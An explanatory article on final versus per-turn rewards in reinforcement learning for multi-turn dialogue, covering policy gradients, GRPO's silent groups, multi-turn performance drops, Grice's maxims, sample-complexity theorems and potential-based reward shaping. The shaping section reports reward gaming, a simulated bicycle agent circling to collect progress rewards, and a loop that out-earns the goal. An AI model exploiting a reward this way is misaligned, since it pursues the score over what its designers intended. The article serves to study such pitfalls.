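# Final rewards and per-utterance rewards in training language models for multi-turn dialogue

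## How language models are trained on whole conversations

A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train a model to predict text that people have written. They then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program gives each one a score called the reward, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.

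When the task is one question with a checkable answer, the reward clearly belongs to that answer. A conversation has many messages, and its success or failure usually shows only at the end. Developers can give one *final reward* when the conversation is over, or add *per-turn rewards* for single messages. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each message contributed. A survey by Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 credit assignment methods that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026, more than half of them at least partly for models that act over many turns.

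### A conversation as a decision process

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for two near the station on Friday evening. The user has a shellfish allergy but does not mention it. One assistant asks whether either guest has dietary needs, learns of the allergy and books a suitable restaurant. Another assistant books a well-reviewed place nearby without asking. The final reward is 1 if both guests can eat safely at the restaurant and 0 otherwise.

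Researchers treat multi-turn dialogue as a decision process, in which an agent in each situation (*state*) picks an *action* that leads to a new state. The state $s_t$ at turn $t$ is the transcript so far, and the action $a_t$ is the model's next utterance (one complete message). Adding this utterance and the user's reply to the transcript produces the next state. The model acts as a *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible utterance in a given state, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. One whole conversation is an *episode*.

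The outcome of a multi-turn task depends on facts that the policy cannot see because the transcript omits them, such as the allergy. Zhang therefore classes these tasks as *partially observable*. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) represents the user's side as a record with four entries: the function the user wants (finding a restaurant), its arguments (city, cuisine), the arguments revealed so far, and the correct answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for a good restaurant in New York and only later adds, "I am vegan." The user's intent has not changed, but the assistant now knows more of it. Users can also revise an argument, such as changing the city from New York to Brooklyn, or switch to another task.

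The partner's beliefs are also hidden. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) describes false agreements, in which two partners who see different parts of a situation wrongly think they have settled something. The guessing assistant and its user end their conversation in a false agreement of this kind.

Developers can assign rewards at the level of the token, the utterance or the episode. At the token level, every token counts as an action. At the utterance level, each message gets one score, and at the episode level, the whole conversation gets one. The choice matters more as episodes get longer. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, the model averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, so an episode-level reward would give a single score to an episode of that length.

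A reward is *sparse* if most actions receive none, *delayed* if it arrives well after the action that earned it, and *dense* if most actions receive their own score. The final reward for the restaurant booking is both sparse and delayed. Scoring every message would make the reward dense, but it could still be delayed, for instance if the grader waits for the user's answer.

### From a score to a change in the model

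Most of this training uses *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more probable when things went better than expected after it, and less probable when they went worse. The standard formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\bigl(G_t-b(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it fastest. The right-hand side shows how to estimate that direction from many conversations $\tau$ that the model holds, each $T$ turns long. For every utterance, we compute the change in weights that would make it more probable, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and multiply it by how well the conversation went from there on, compared with a reference value. We then add up these products over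 the turns and average over the conversations. The user's messages need no term because their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the algorithm needs a user to talk to but no model of how the user behaves.

The *return* $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from turn $t$ onwards, sometimes with later rewards scaled down. If the only reward is a final reward $R$ and it isn't scaled down, then $G_t=R$ at every turn, so the greeting, the question about diet and the booking all have the same return.

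The reference value $b(s_t)$ is the *baseline*. It may depend on the situation but not on the utterance chosen. Subtracting it leaves the average direction unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible utterances add up to 1 and so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0.$$

A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. The usual choice is $V(s)$, the average return from situation $s$. The *advantage* of an action $a$ in that situation is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking $a$ in $s$.

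Suppose, in the booking example, that asking leads to a safe dinner 90% of the time and guessing 60% of the time, and that the policy does each equally often. Then $V=0.75$, the advantage of asking is $+0.15$ and that of guessing is $-0.15$. These averages can't be seen in a single conversation. When a guess leads to a safe dinner, the update uses $1-0.75=+0.25$ and makes guessing *more* probable. When a guess fails, the update uses $-0.75$. The updates average to the correct advantage of guessing, $0.6\times0.25-0.4\times0.75=-0.15$, only over many conversations.

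*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. It uses the ratio $\rho_t$ of an action's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced it. PPO maximises the average of $\min\bigl(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)$, where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once an action with a positive estimated advantage has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate $V$ and supplies a baseline at each token. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained on human preferences. Zhang notes that researchers still disagree about how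 good such critics are for language models.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, doesn't use a critic. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four booking conversations succeed, each success gets an advantage of about $+0.58$ and the failure gets $-1.73$. Every token the model wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a good question in the same conversation. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter outputs. If a single wrong step at turn 3 makes a long episode fail, dozens of correct steps after it get the same penalty.

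### Simulated partners and automatic graders

Training on whole conversations requires many of them, and human partners are slow and expensive. Developers therefore mostly use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the human. Its instructions include information the assistant cannot see, such as a diner's allergy. The alternative is *self-play*, in which copies of the model talk to each other, for example as a diner and a booking clerk.

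*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulated user that improvised freely could drift from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong time. Its simulator instead works in three steps: one model call interprets the assistant's last message, fixed rules decide what the user does next, and another model call writes the user's message.

Where the task allows, a program can check the result and assign the score. Otherwise developers use a *judge model*, a language model that grades utterances or conversations according to a written prompt, or a *reward model*, a model trained to predict a score, typically using examples of human preference. Some methods combine a model with a program. In TurnFlow, for example, a language model extracts the relevant evidence from the final response, and ordinary code decides whether it passes.

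### What training on single replies misses

It takes less work to give the model a fixed transcript, have it write the next message and grade only that message. Graded this way, the question about dietary needs looks worse than the guess, because the question books nothing and the guess looks like a finished job. Tack and colleagues observe that developers still train and test language models mostly on single, fully specified requests. Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, argue that the usual training on human ratings pushes models to answer even when a clarifying question would lead to a better response.

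*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how much models' performance drops in multi-turn conversation. The researchers took complete instructions for six kinds of task, cut them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, they split a word problem about a boy making snowballs into five short messages, which included the question of how long until he is ready, the number he makes per hour, and the number that melt. All 15 models did worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, with an average drop of 39%. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces in a single message.

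In the conference version, Laban and colleagues (2026) ran each instruction ten times. The score a model reached in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Like the guessing assistant, the models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. The scoring was generous because it counted the best attempt in each conversation, and the simulated user eventually supplied every piece of the instruction, whatever the assistant did. A real diner may never mention the allergy unless asked, so failing to ask probably does more harm in practice than these results show.

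Those models are now old, but newer ones still show the drop, to varying degrees. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reran 414 of the tasks on eight models, and mean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on programming, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Tack and colleagues, whose simulated users also changed their minds, saw GPT 5.5 drop from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics after six changes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on software repair. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, reported an average loss of 11.7% for assistants that look up documents before answering. A single percentage for "multi-turn degradation" is therefore of little use without the task it was measured on.

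*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how individual assistant replies affect the outcome of a conversation. The researchers took conversations that had gone wrong on tasks the model could solve from a complete instruction. They replaced one earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and let the model continue. On tasks with a right-or-wrong score, 76 of 157 failed conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Across all the conversations tested, more than half of the replacements made no difference, and about a tenth made the result worse. So a few utterances often decide the outcome, and rewarding all of them equally ignores this. The researchers repeated 60 of the strongest interventions, and 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs, so some of the reversals were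 luck. Because the user messages were fixed, the experiment also cannot show how a user would have responded to a better reply.

It is less certain that single-reply training *causes* the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports that having another model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions recovers much of the loss. Training on conversations also helps. Models trained with the self-teaching method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) regained 75% to 100% of what they had lost on mathematics, although the smallest model lost some single-message accuracy. Both results suggest that the models already had the underlying skill.

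The training method in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* shows the limits of such repairs. One copy of the model is given the complete task in a single message, another is given the whole dialogue, and the second is trained to bring its final answer closer to what the first would have written. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points on average. But the earlier replies in the dialogue get no training signal. A model can learn to make better use of a messy transcript this way, but it will not learn to ask about the allergy unless the training gives credit to the question.

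### What makes an utterance helpful

A reward for single utterances presupposes some idea of what a good one is. The classic account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His *cooperative principle*, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, apply to chatbots, asks speakers to contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Four maxims spell it out:

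- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose needs, and not much more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, orderly and no longer than necessary.

If an assistant books a restaurant without knowing what the two guests need and then says it will suit them both, the assistant violates Grice's maxim of quality, even if the restaurant turns out to be fine.

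*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises a 1991 account of conversation by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. In this account, partners build up *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. One presents something, the other shows that they have understood it, and they move on once their understanding is good enough for their purpose. They also try to keep their combined effort low. Offering something provisional and checking it often takes less work overall than composing a perfect message. A short question about diet, for example, is much less trouble than a ruined dinner. Poelitz and colleagues cite studies in which language models ask for clarification at a different rate from people, and they list doing too little to establish common ground among the models'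 known weaknesses.

It is hard to turn the maxims into a formula that scores each utterance on all four and adds up the results. One reason is that the maxims are underspecified. Miehling and colleagues rewrote them as explicit requirements for chatbots and still had to ask for a "sufficient" amount of information without "unnecessary" details, words that they admit are partly subjective. The maxims also overlap. A rambling answer violates both quantity and manner, so a simple sum would penalize it twice. One can separate the two in principle, since quantity concerns which pieces of information a message contains and manner concerns how efficiently it conveys them, but a grader would have to make that distinction in every message. The maxim of quality also hardly applies to the most useful utterance in the restaurant example, because a question is neither true nor false. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel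 conclude from such differences between kinds of utterance that no single standard is likely to fit them all.

The largest obstacle to designing per-turn rewards is that an utterance's value depends on context. "Do you have any dietary needs?" is a useful question before a restaurant booking but not before an order of printer paper, and it wastes a turn if the customer's allergy is already on file. Its value depends on what the user knows and the assistant does not, which the transcript leaves out. Designers therefore have to measure something narrower than cooperation, such as how far a message moves the listener towards the right answer.

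## What theory says about learning from one reward at the end

### One number for every utterance

When the only reward comes at the end, the return in the policy-gradient formula is the same number $R$ at every turn. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, therefore multiply the term for every action by $R$. The terms for irrelevant utterances average to zero over many conversations, so the gradient is correct on average, but they add noise in any one conversation.

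Suppose the assistant speaks ten times and each time picks utterance A or B. At turn 3, A leads to success ($R=1$) and B to failure ($R=0$). The other nine choices don't affect the reward. The policy has one weight per turn, a *logit* $\theta_t$, and picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta_t})$. Every $\theta_t$ starts at 0, so this probability starts at 0.5. At that point, the derivative of the chosen utterance's log-probability with respect to $\theta_t$ is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B.

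At an irrelevant turn, a conversation contributes $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ to the gradient if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the contribution has mean 0 and variance $0.5\times0.25=0.125$. At turn 3, the contribution is $+0.5$ after A and 0 after B, so it has mean 0.25 and variance 0.0625. The variances over all ten turns sum to $9\times0.125+0.0625=1.1875$. If only turn 3 received the reward, the total variance would be 0.0625 and the average gradient would be the same.

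Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 changes the reward to $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The contribution from each irrelevant turn then has a variance of 0.0625. The contribution from turn 3 has zero variance, because it is $+0.25$ whichever utterance the policy picks.

| Turns that receive the reward | Summed variance, no baseline | Summed variance, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.1875 | 0.5625 |
| Turns 1 to 3 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
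| Only turn 3 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The middle row describes a reward that arrives straight after turn 3. Turns 4 to 10 get no credit for it, but turns 1 and 2 still do. A perfect critic would reduce the figure for a final reward to the same 0.125, because it would predict the outcome exactly once turn 3 was over, leaving the later turns with an advantage of zero.

Averaging over $N$ conversations divides the variance by $N$. The signal in this example is a gradient of 0.25 at one turn, or 0.0625 when squared. With a final reward, the noise shrinks to the size of the signal after nine conversations with the baseline and 19 without it. If each conversation had 100 such turns, it would take 99 conversations with the baseline. The number of conversations needed therefore grows in proportion to their length, which is undesirable but manageable. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language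 Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives this higher variance as one reason to turn scores for whole texts into scores for tokens.

### When a whole group scores alike

The example has a success rate of 50%. Hard tasks often start much lower, and GRPO then often gets no signal at all, since every advantage is zero in a group that succeeds or fails as a whole. With a success rate $p$ and $g$ independent conversations per group, the probability of such a group is

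$$p^g+(1-p)^g.$$

At a success rate of 5%, all eight conversations in a group fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%, so about two thirds of groups provide no learning signal. All conversations fail in 44% of groups of 16 and in less than 4% of groups of 64. With groups of eight, most groups provide no signal once the success rate drops below about 8%.

In practice, 85% of the groups had no gradient at the worst point of one training run in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026). *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the usual loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens. Across training checkpoints in *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at $-0.86$ with the model's relative performance. That fits the theory, although a weaker model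 would also fail more often for other reasons.

At a 5% success rate, even the groups that carry a signal are not very informative. About 83% of them contain exactly one success. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ are the numbers of failures and successes in the group. One success in a group of eight therefore gets $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, while each failure gets $-0.38$. The successful conversation carries as much weight as the seven failures together, and that weight applies to its good and bad utterances alike.

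Developers have several remedies that leave the final reward unchanged. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some, including the "dynamic sampling" of a method called DAPO, which detects groups without a signal and samples again. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which compares each conversation with a fixed threshold instead of the group's mean, so that every success counts $+1$ and every failure $-1$. Training on a group of failures then shifts probability from the utterances in that group to others. The paper proves that a small step of this kind raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds.

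The fixed threshold amounts to a baseline of 0.5, which is far from the average reward when only 5% of conversations succeed. At an irrelevant turn like those in the example, this baseline makes the variance about five times what it would be with a baseline of 0.05.

### What delay, a random partner and other speakers add

Delaying a reward does not by itself destroy information. In the ten-turn example, turn 3 settles the outcome, so a score given at turn 10 reflects that choice as clearly as one given right after it. Random events between an utterance and the score destroy information when they can undo what the utterance achieved.

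Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how fast the statistical difference between a good and a bad step shrinks as more steps follow. Let $\eta$ be the largest share of that difference that can survive one further step. After $k$ further steps, at most $\eta^k$ of it remains, and the number of episodes needed to tell good from bad grows at least as fast as $(1/\eta)^k$. A million episodes can be enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if $\eta=0.9$, but only up to about 32 if $\eta=0.7$.

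Suppose the assistant in a dialogue is either on the right track or the wrong one, and each later exchange has a 10% chance of switching it to the other. Emadi's formula for two states gives $\eta=(1-2\times0.1)^2=0.64$. Judging an utterance nine exchanges before the end then takes about $1/0.64^9\approx56$ times as many conversations as judging the last utterance.

However, the early utterance also matters less in such a dialogue. Being on the right track at the end determines success, while being on it nine exchanges earlier raises the chance of success by only 13 percentage points. Emadi's bound is therefore most severe for utterances whose effects mostly fade. But if nobody mentions the allergy, the effect lasts until dinner, and $\eta$ is close to 1.

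Sampling more conversations from the same starting point has limited benefit because their outcomes tend to be correlated. Emadi shows that if the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.1, even a very large group of conversations is no more useful than ten independent ones.

A random partner also adds noise directly to the score. Suppose that in the ten-turn example the user sometimes misunderstands, so that A at turn 3 leads to success 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. With the baseline of 0.5, the summed variance rises only from 0.5625 to 0.6025. But the gradient at turn 3 falls from 0.25 to 0.15, so averaging the noise down to the size of the signal takes about 27 conversations instead of nine. Even if only turn 3 received the reward, it would take about two conversations, because the user's misunderstandings would still affect the score.

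Other speakers' choices add noise of their own, for instance in self-play. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) approximates the variance of one agent's gradient as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}}+(N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. In a two-party conversation this adds a single term, but in a large group the noise from the others dominates. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a simple cooperative game in which the chance that a one-sample gradient points in a helpful direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance in that game actually *decreases* as agents join, so low variance is no proof of a useful signal. GRPO's groups of failures are another example, with no variance and no information.

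### Learning from a fixed set of conversations

Theorists study a problem's *sample complexity*, which is the number of episodes *any* algorithm would need to find a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Here, $H$ is the number of turns in an episode.

The positive results mostly rest on comparing conversations that overlap. If two conversations pass through the same situations and differ in one utterance, the difference between their final scores measures what that utterance was worth, apart from noise. More generally, each conversation gives an equation in which the unknown rewards of its turns add up to its final score. With enough overlapping conversations, an algorithm can solve for the rewards of single turns. Efroni and colleagues do this by least squares for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. They prove that the *regret*, the total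 reward lost by not using the best policy from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

In many dialogue tasks, the only feedback is whether the dialogue succeeded. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar square-root bound for this case, assuming that the probability of success is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a weighted sum of known features of the episode. The bound grows polynomially with the number of turns, situations and actions, but it also includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. The basic algorithm may take too long to run, and the faster version needs further assumptions.

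Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study *offline* learning, in which the algorithm has a fixed log of episodes and can't hold new ones. They fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. The fitted rewards then predict the value of a new policy $\pi$ with an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

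where $n$ is the number of logged episodes, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures how well the log covers the new policy. If $\pi$ reaches some combination of situation and action ten times as often as the policy that produced the log, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at least 10.

Jia and colleagues show that when many episodes pass through the same situations, large errors in a fitted per-turn reward show up in the episode totals. In a single episode, a reward that is too high by 1 at turn 2 and too low by 1 at turn 5 still gives the right total. But episodes reach and leave a shared situation by different routes, and the errors cancel in every combination only if the error before that situation is nearly constant and so is the error after it. They conclude that, given good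 coverage, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, apart from factors polynomial in $H$.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the size of the polynomial factor. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the goal is to maximise their sum. Learning from final scores can then require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, even with good coverage, two actions per step and no randomness in how the situation develops. A rough calculation gives the same figure. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, the algorithm must estimate the value of each of the $H$ choices to within about $\varepsilon/H$. The final score can vary from 0 to $H$, so averaging $n$ scores leaves an error of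 about $H/\sqrt n$, which equals $\varepsilon/H$ when $n=H^4/\varepsilon^2$. For per-step rewards, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. If per-step methods can reach that bound, learning from a single final score can require about $H$ times as many episodes.

When success requires every step to be right, the number of episodes needed to learn from a final reward can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An example is a combination lock with $H$ binary digits that shows only whether it opened. A failed attempt rules out just one of the $2^H$ combinations, whereas one attempt would reveal the whole combination if the lock showed which digits were right. Ren and Xie prove that in problems of this kind an offline learner needs more than $2^{H-2}$ episodes to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. That is 256 episodes for ten steps and 262,144 for twenty. Their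 result does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because the theorem requires the score to be a sum of step rewards and the lock's score is a product.

### Coverability

In *online* learning the policy holds new conversations as it learns, so there is no fixed log whose coverage one could measure. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask how good the best possible log would be. For policies in a class $\Pi$, they define the *coverability* of a problem as

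$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h$ is the distribution of such pairs in the imagined log. If $C_{\text{cov}}=8$, there is one collection of examples in which every pair appears at least an eighth as often as under any policy in the class. The learner doesn't need to have this collection. It is enough that one could exist.

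Coverability is low when different policies reach the same few situations. It never exceeds the number of situations times the number of actions, and it can be much smaller. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a video game has a vast number of possible screens but few underlying game states, and its coverability depends on the number of those states.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner that sees only final rewards can find a near-best policy in a number of episodes of order

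$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the functions it has to learn. The total reward must lie between 0 and 1. (The $H^3$ is thus not comparable with Ren and Xie's $H^4$, where the total can reach $H$.) The learner must also have a set of candidate functions that contains good approximations of the true rewards and values, and another that can represent the result of looking one step ahead from any candidate. Under these conditions, per-step rewards would improve the known bound by only about a factor of $H$.

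The algorithm behind this bound is very different from GRPO. It acts on the most optimistic estimate that fits its data. For each possible number of steps, it also runs a separate episode in which it switches to a fixed reference policy after that many steps. It has to fit rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to the outcomes first and exploring afterwards can prevent the learner from ever collecting the data it needs.

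They also construct a two-step problem that is very hard to learn from the final reward alone. The learner knows how actions lead to new situations, and the rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers through a simple formula. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough when the learner sees a reward after each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with $d$ when it sees only the final reward. Learning from the total is then as hard as a known search problem in which almost every action gives the same reward and only actions close to one hidden direction give more. Since there are just two steps, the difficulty comes from adding the rewards together and not from a long delay. The example is compatible with the upper bound because a problem with so many different actions has a very large coverability.

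### Transcripts that almost never repeat

To apply these theorems to dialogue, one must decide which situations count as the same. Suppose the only things that matter in the restaurant booking are whether the assistant knows the guests' diet and whether it knows their budget. There are then four situations, and with two possible utterances in each, coverability is at most 8. For ten turns and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression of Chen and colleagues gives 800,000 episodes, not counting the factors it leaves out. It is therefore more useful for showing how the number of episodes grows than for estimating how many are needed.

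In training, though, the state is usually the whole transcript. If the model chooses between two utterances each turn, there are 1,024 combinations of transcript and utterance at turn ten, even if the user's replies are completely predictable. If the policy class contains every policy, then for each combination, some policy reaches it with certainty, so coverability is 1,024. With a thousand plausible utterances per turn, coverability would be $10^{30}$.

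Keeping the policy close to the original model helps, but the problem still grows with length. A policy that makes each utterance up to twice as probable as before can make a ten-turn transcript up to 1,024 times as probable. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is difficult for language models trained token by token, because the last state contains the whole text, so covering states and actions amounts to covering entire texts. Emadi also notes that their equivalence result does not apply where the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length.

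The guarantees in these theorems contain the same coverage term as the corresponding guarantees for per-turn rewards, and both become too weak to use once transcripts stop repeating. So the theorems don't show that a final reward is good enough for dialogue, or that per-turn rewards would fix the problem.

A huge upper bound doesn't prove that learning is impossible. "Any allergies?" and "Do you have dietary needs?" are different strings, but a language model can treat them almost alike, and what it learns from one conversation carries over to others. Dialogue training depends on this generalisation, and none of the theorems measures how well a particular language model does it. The two-step problem is a reason for caution, because its simple structure makes learning easy with per-step rewards but doesn't help when the learner sees only their sum. However, its designers built it as a worst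 case, and nobody has shown that ordinary conversations resemble it.

The theorems also assume per-turn rewards that, when added or otherwise combined, give exactly the objective the designer wants. Nobody has such rewards for a restaurant booking, so designers have to invent a substitute. A bad substitute can teach the model the wrong thing, however often the model receives it.

### When the final reward is not the bottleneck

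There is a serious case that people blame the final reward for problems caused by the training algorithm. Jia and colleagues argue that any gap between training on outcomes and training on steps probably comes from weak algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes. GRPO's silent groups support this view. When all eight responses in a group fail, the grader scores them correctly, but GRPO removes the signal by subtracting the group's mean. Comparing the same scores with a fixed threshold recovers a signal. In the ten-turn example, a perfect critic removes more than three quarters of the variance without any new reward.

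Poor exploration can also limit learning. If a policy never generates a question about diet, no sampled conversation contains one, so a per-turn reward for good questions cannot reinforce it. The designer then has to get the model to try new utterances, for example with better demonstrations or easier tasks. Shaping, which adds rewards along the way, can help only if it rewards something the policy already does at least occasionally. Efroni and colleagues point out that plain policy-gradient methods can need exponentially many episodes when exploration is hard.

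Much also depends on what kind of score arrives at the end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, split an episode into $m$ equal segments and give each segment its own score. They assume that rewards are a linear function of known features, a setting that extends the finite one in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025). If the score is a noisy sum of the rewards in the segment, more segments hardly help, and a single number at the end is nearly as good as many. If it is only a success or a failure, with a probability that depends on that sum through a logistic curve, the regret contains the factor

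$$\sqrt m\,\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. For ten steps and $r_{\max}=1$, this is about 148 with one score at the end, 17 with two scores and 5 with ten. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so when almost every episode succeeds or almost every episode fails, one better action barely changes the result. A developer who has only a pass-or-fail grade might therefore gain a lot from a finer final score, such as the share of the user's requirements that the booking meets, without scoring any single utterance.

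A model can learn something about individual steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for their final judgment of an attempt also became better at finding the first wrong step in it. On a test of agent tasks, accuracy at finding that step rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that reason at length before answering, and by 2.5 points for one that does not.

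The gains were smaller and less regular than in mathematics. To judge a mathematical answer, a model usually has to check each step of the derivation. But an agent's attempt can fail because of missing actions or insufficient evidence, with no clearly wrong step to find. For example, the assistant that books a restaurant without asking about allergies fails even though each of its messages may look fine.

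## What theory says about adding rewards along the way

*Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards for signs of progress to the final reward, and it can change which behaviour earns the most. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

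Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a few positions in a row. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back then earns 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the goal is worth. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the extra rewards.

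### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds the following payment to the reward for each utterance:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

For each turn of delay, the algorithm multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$, delay does not reduce rewards, and the added reward is the new potential minus the old one.

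Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for episodes that end. Take a conversation of $T$ turns that starts in state $s_1$ and ends in state $s_{T+1}$, with original rewards $r_t$. Its shaped return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\bigl[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

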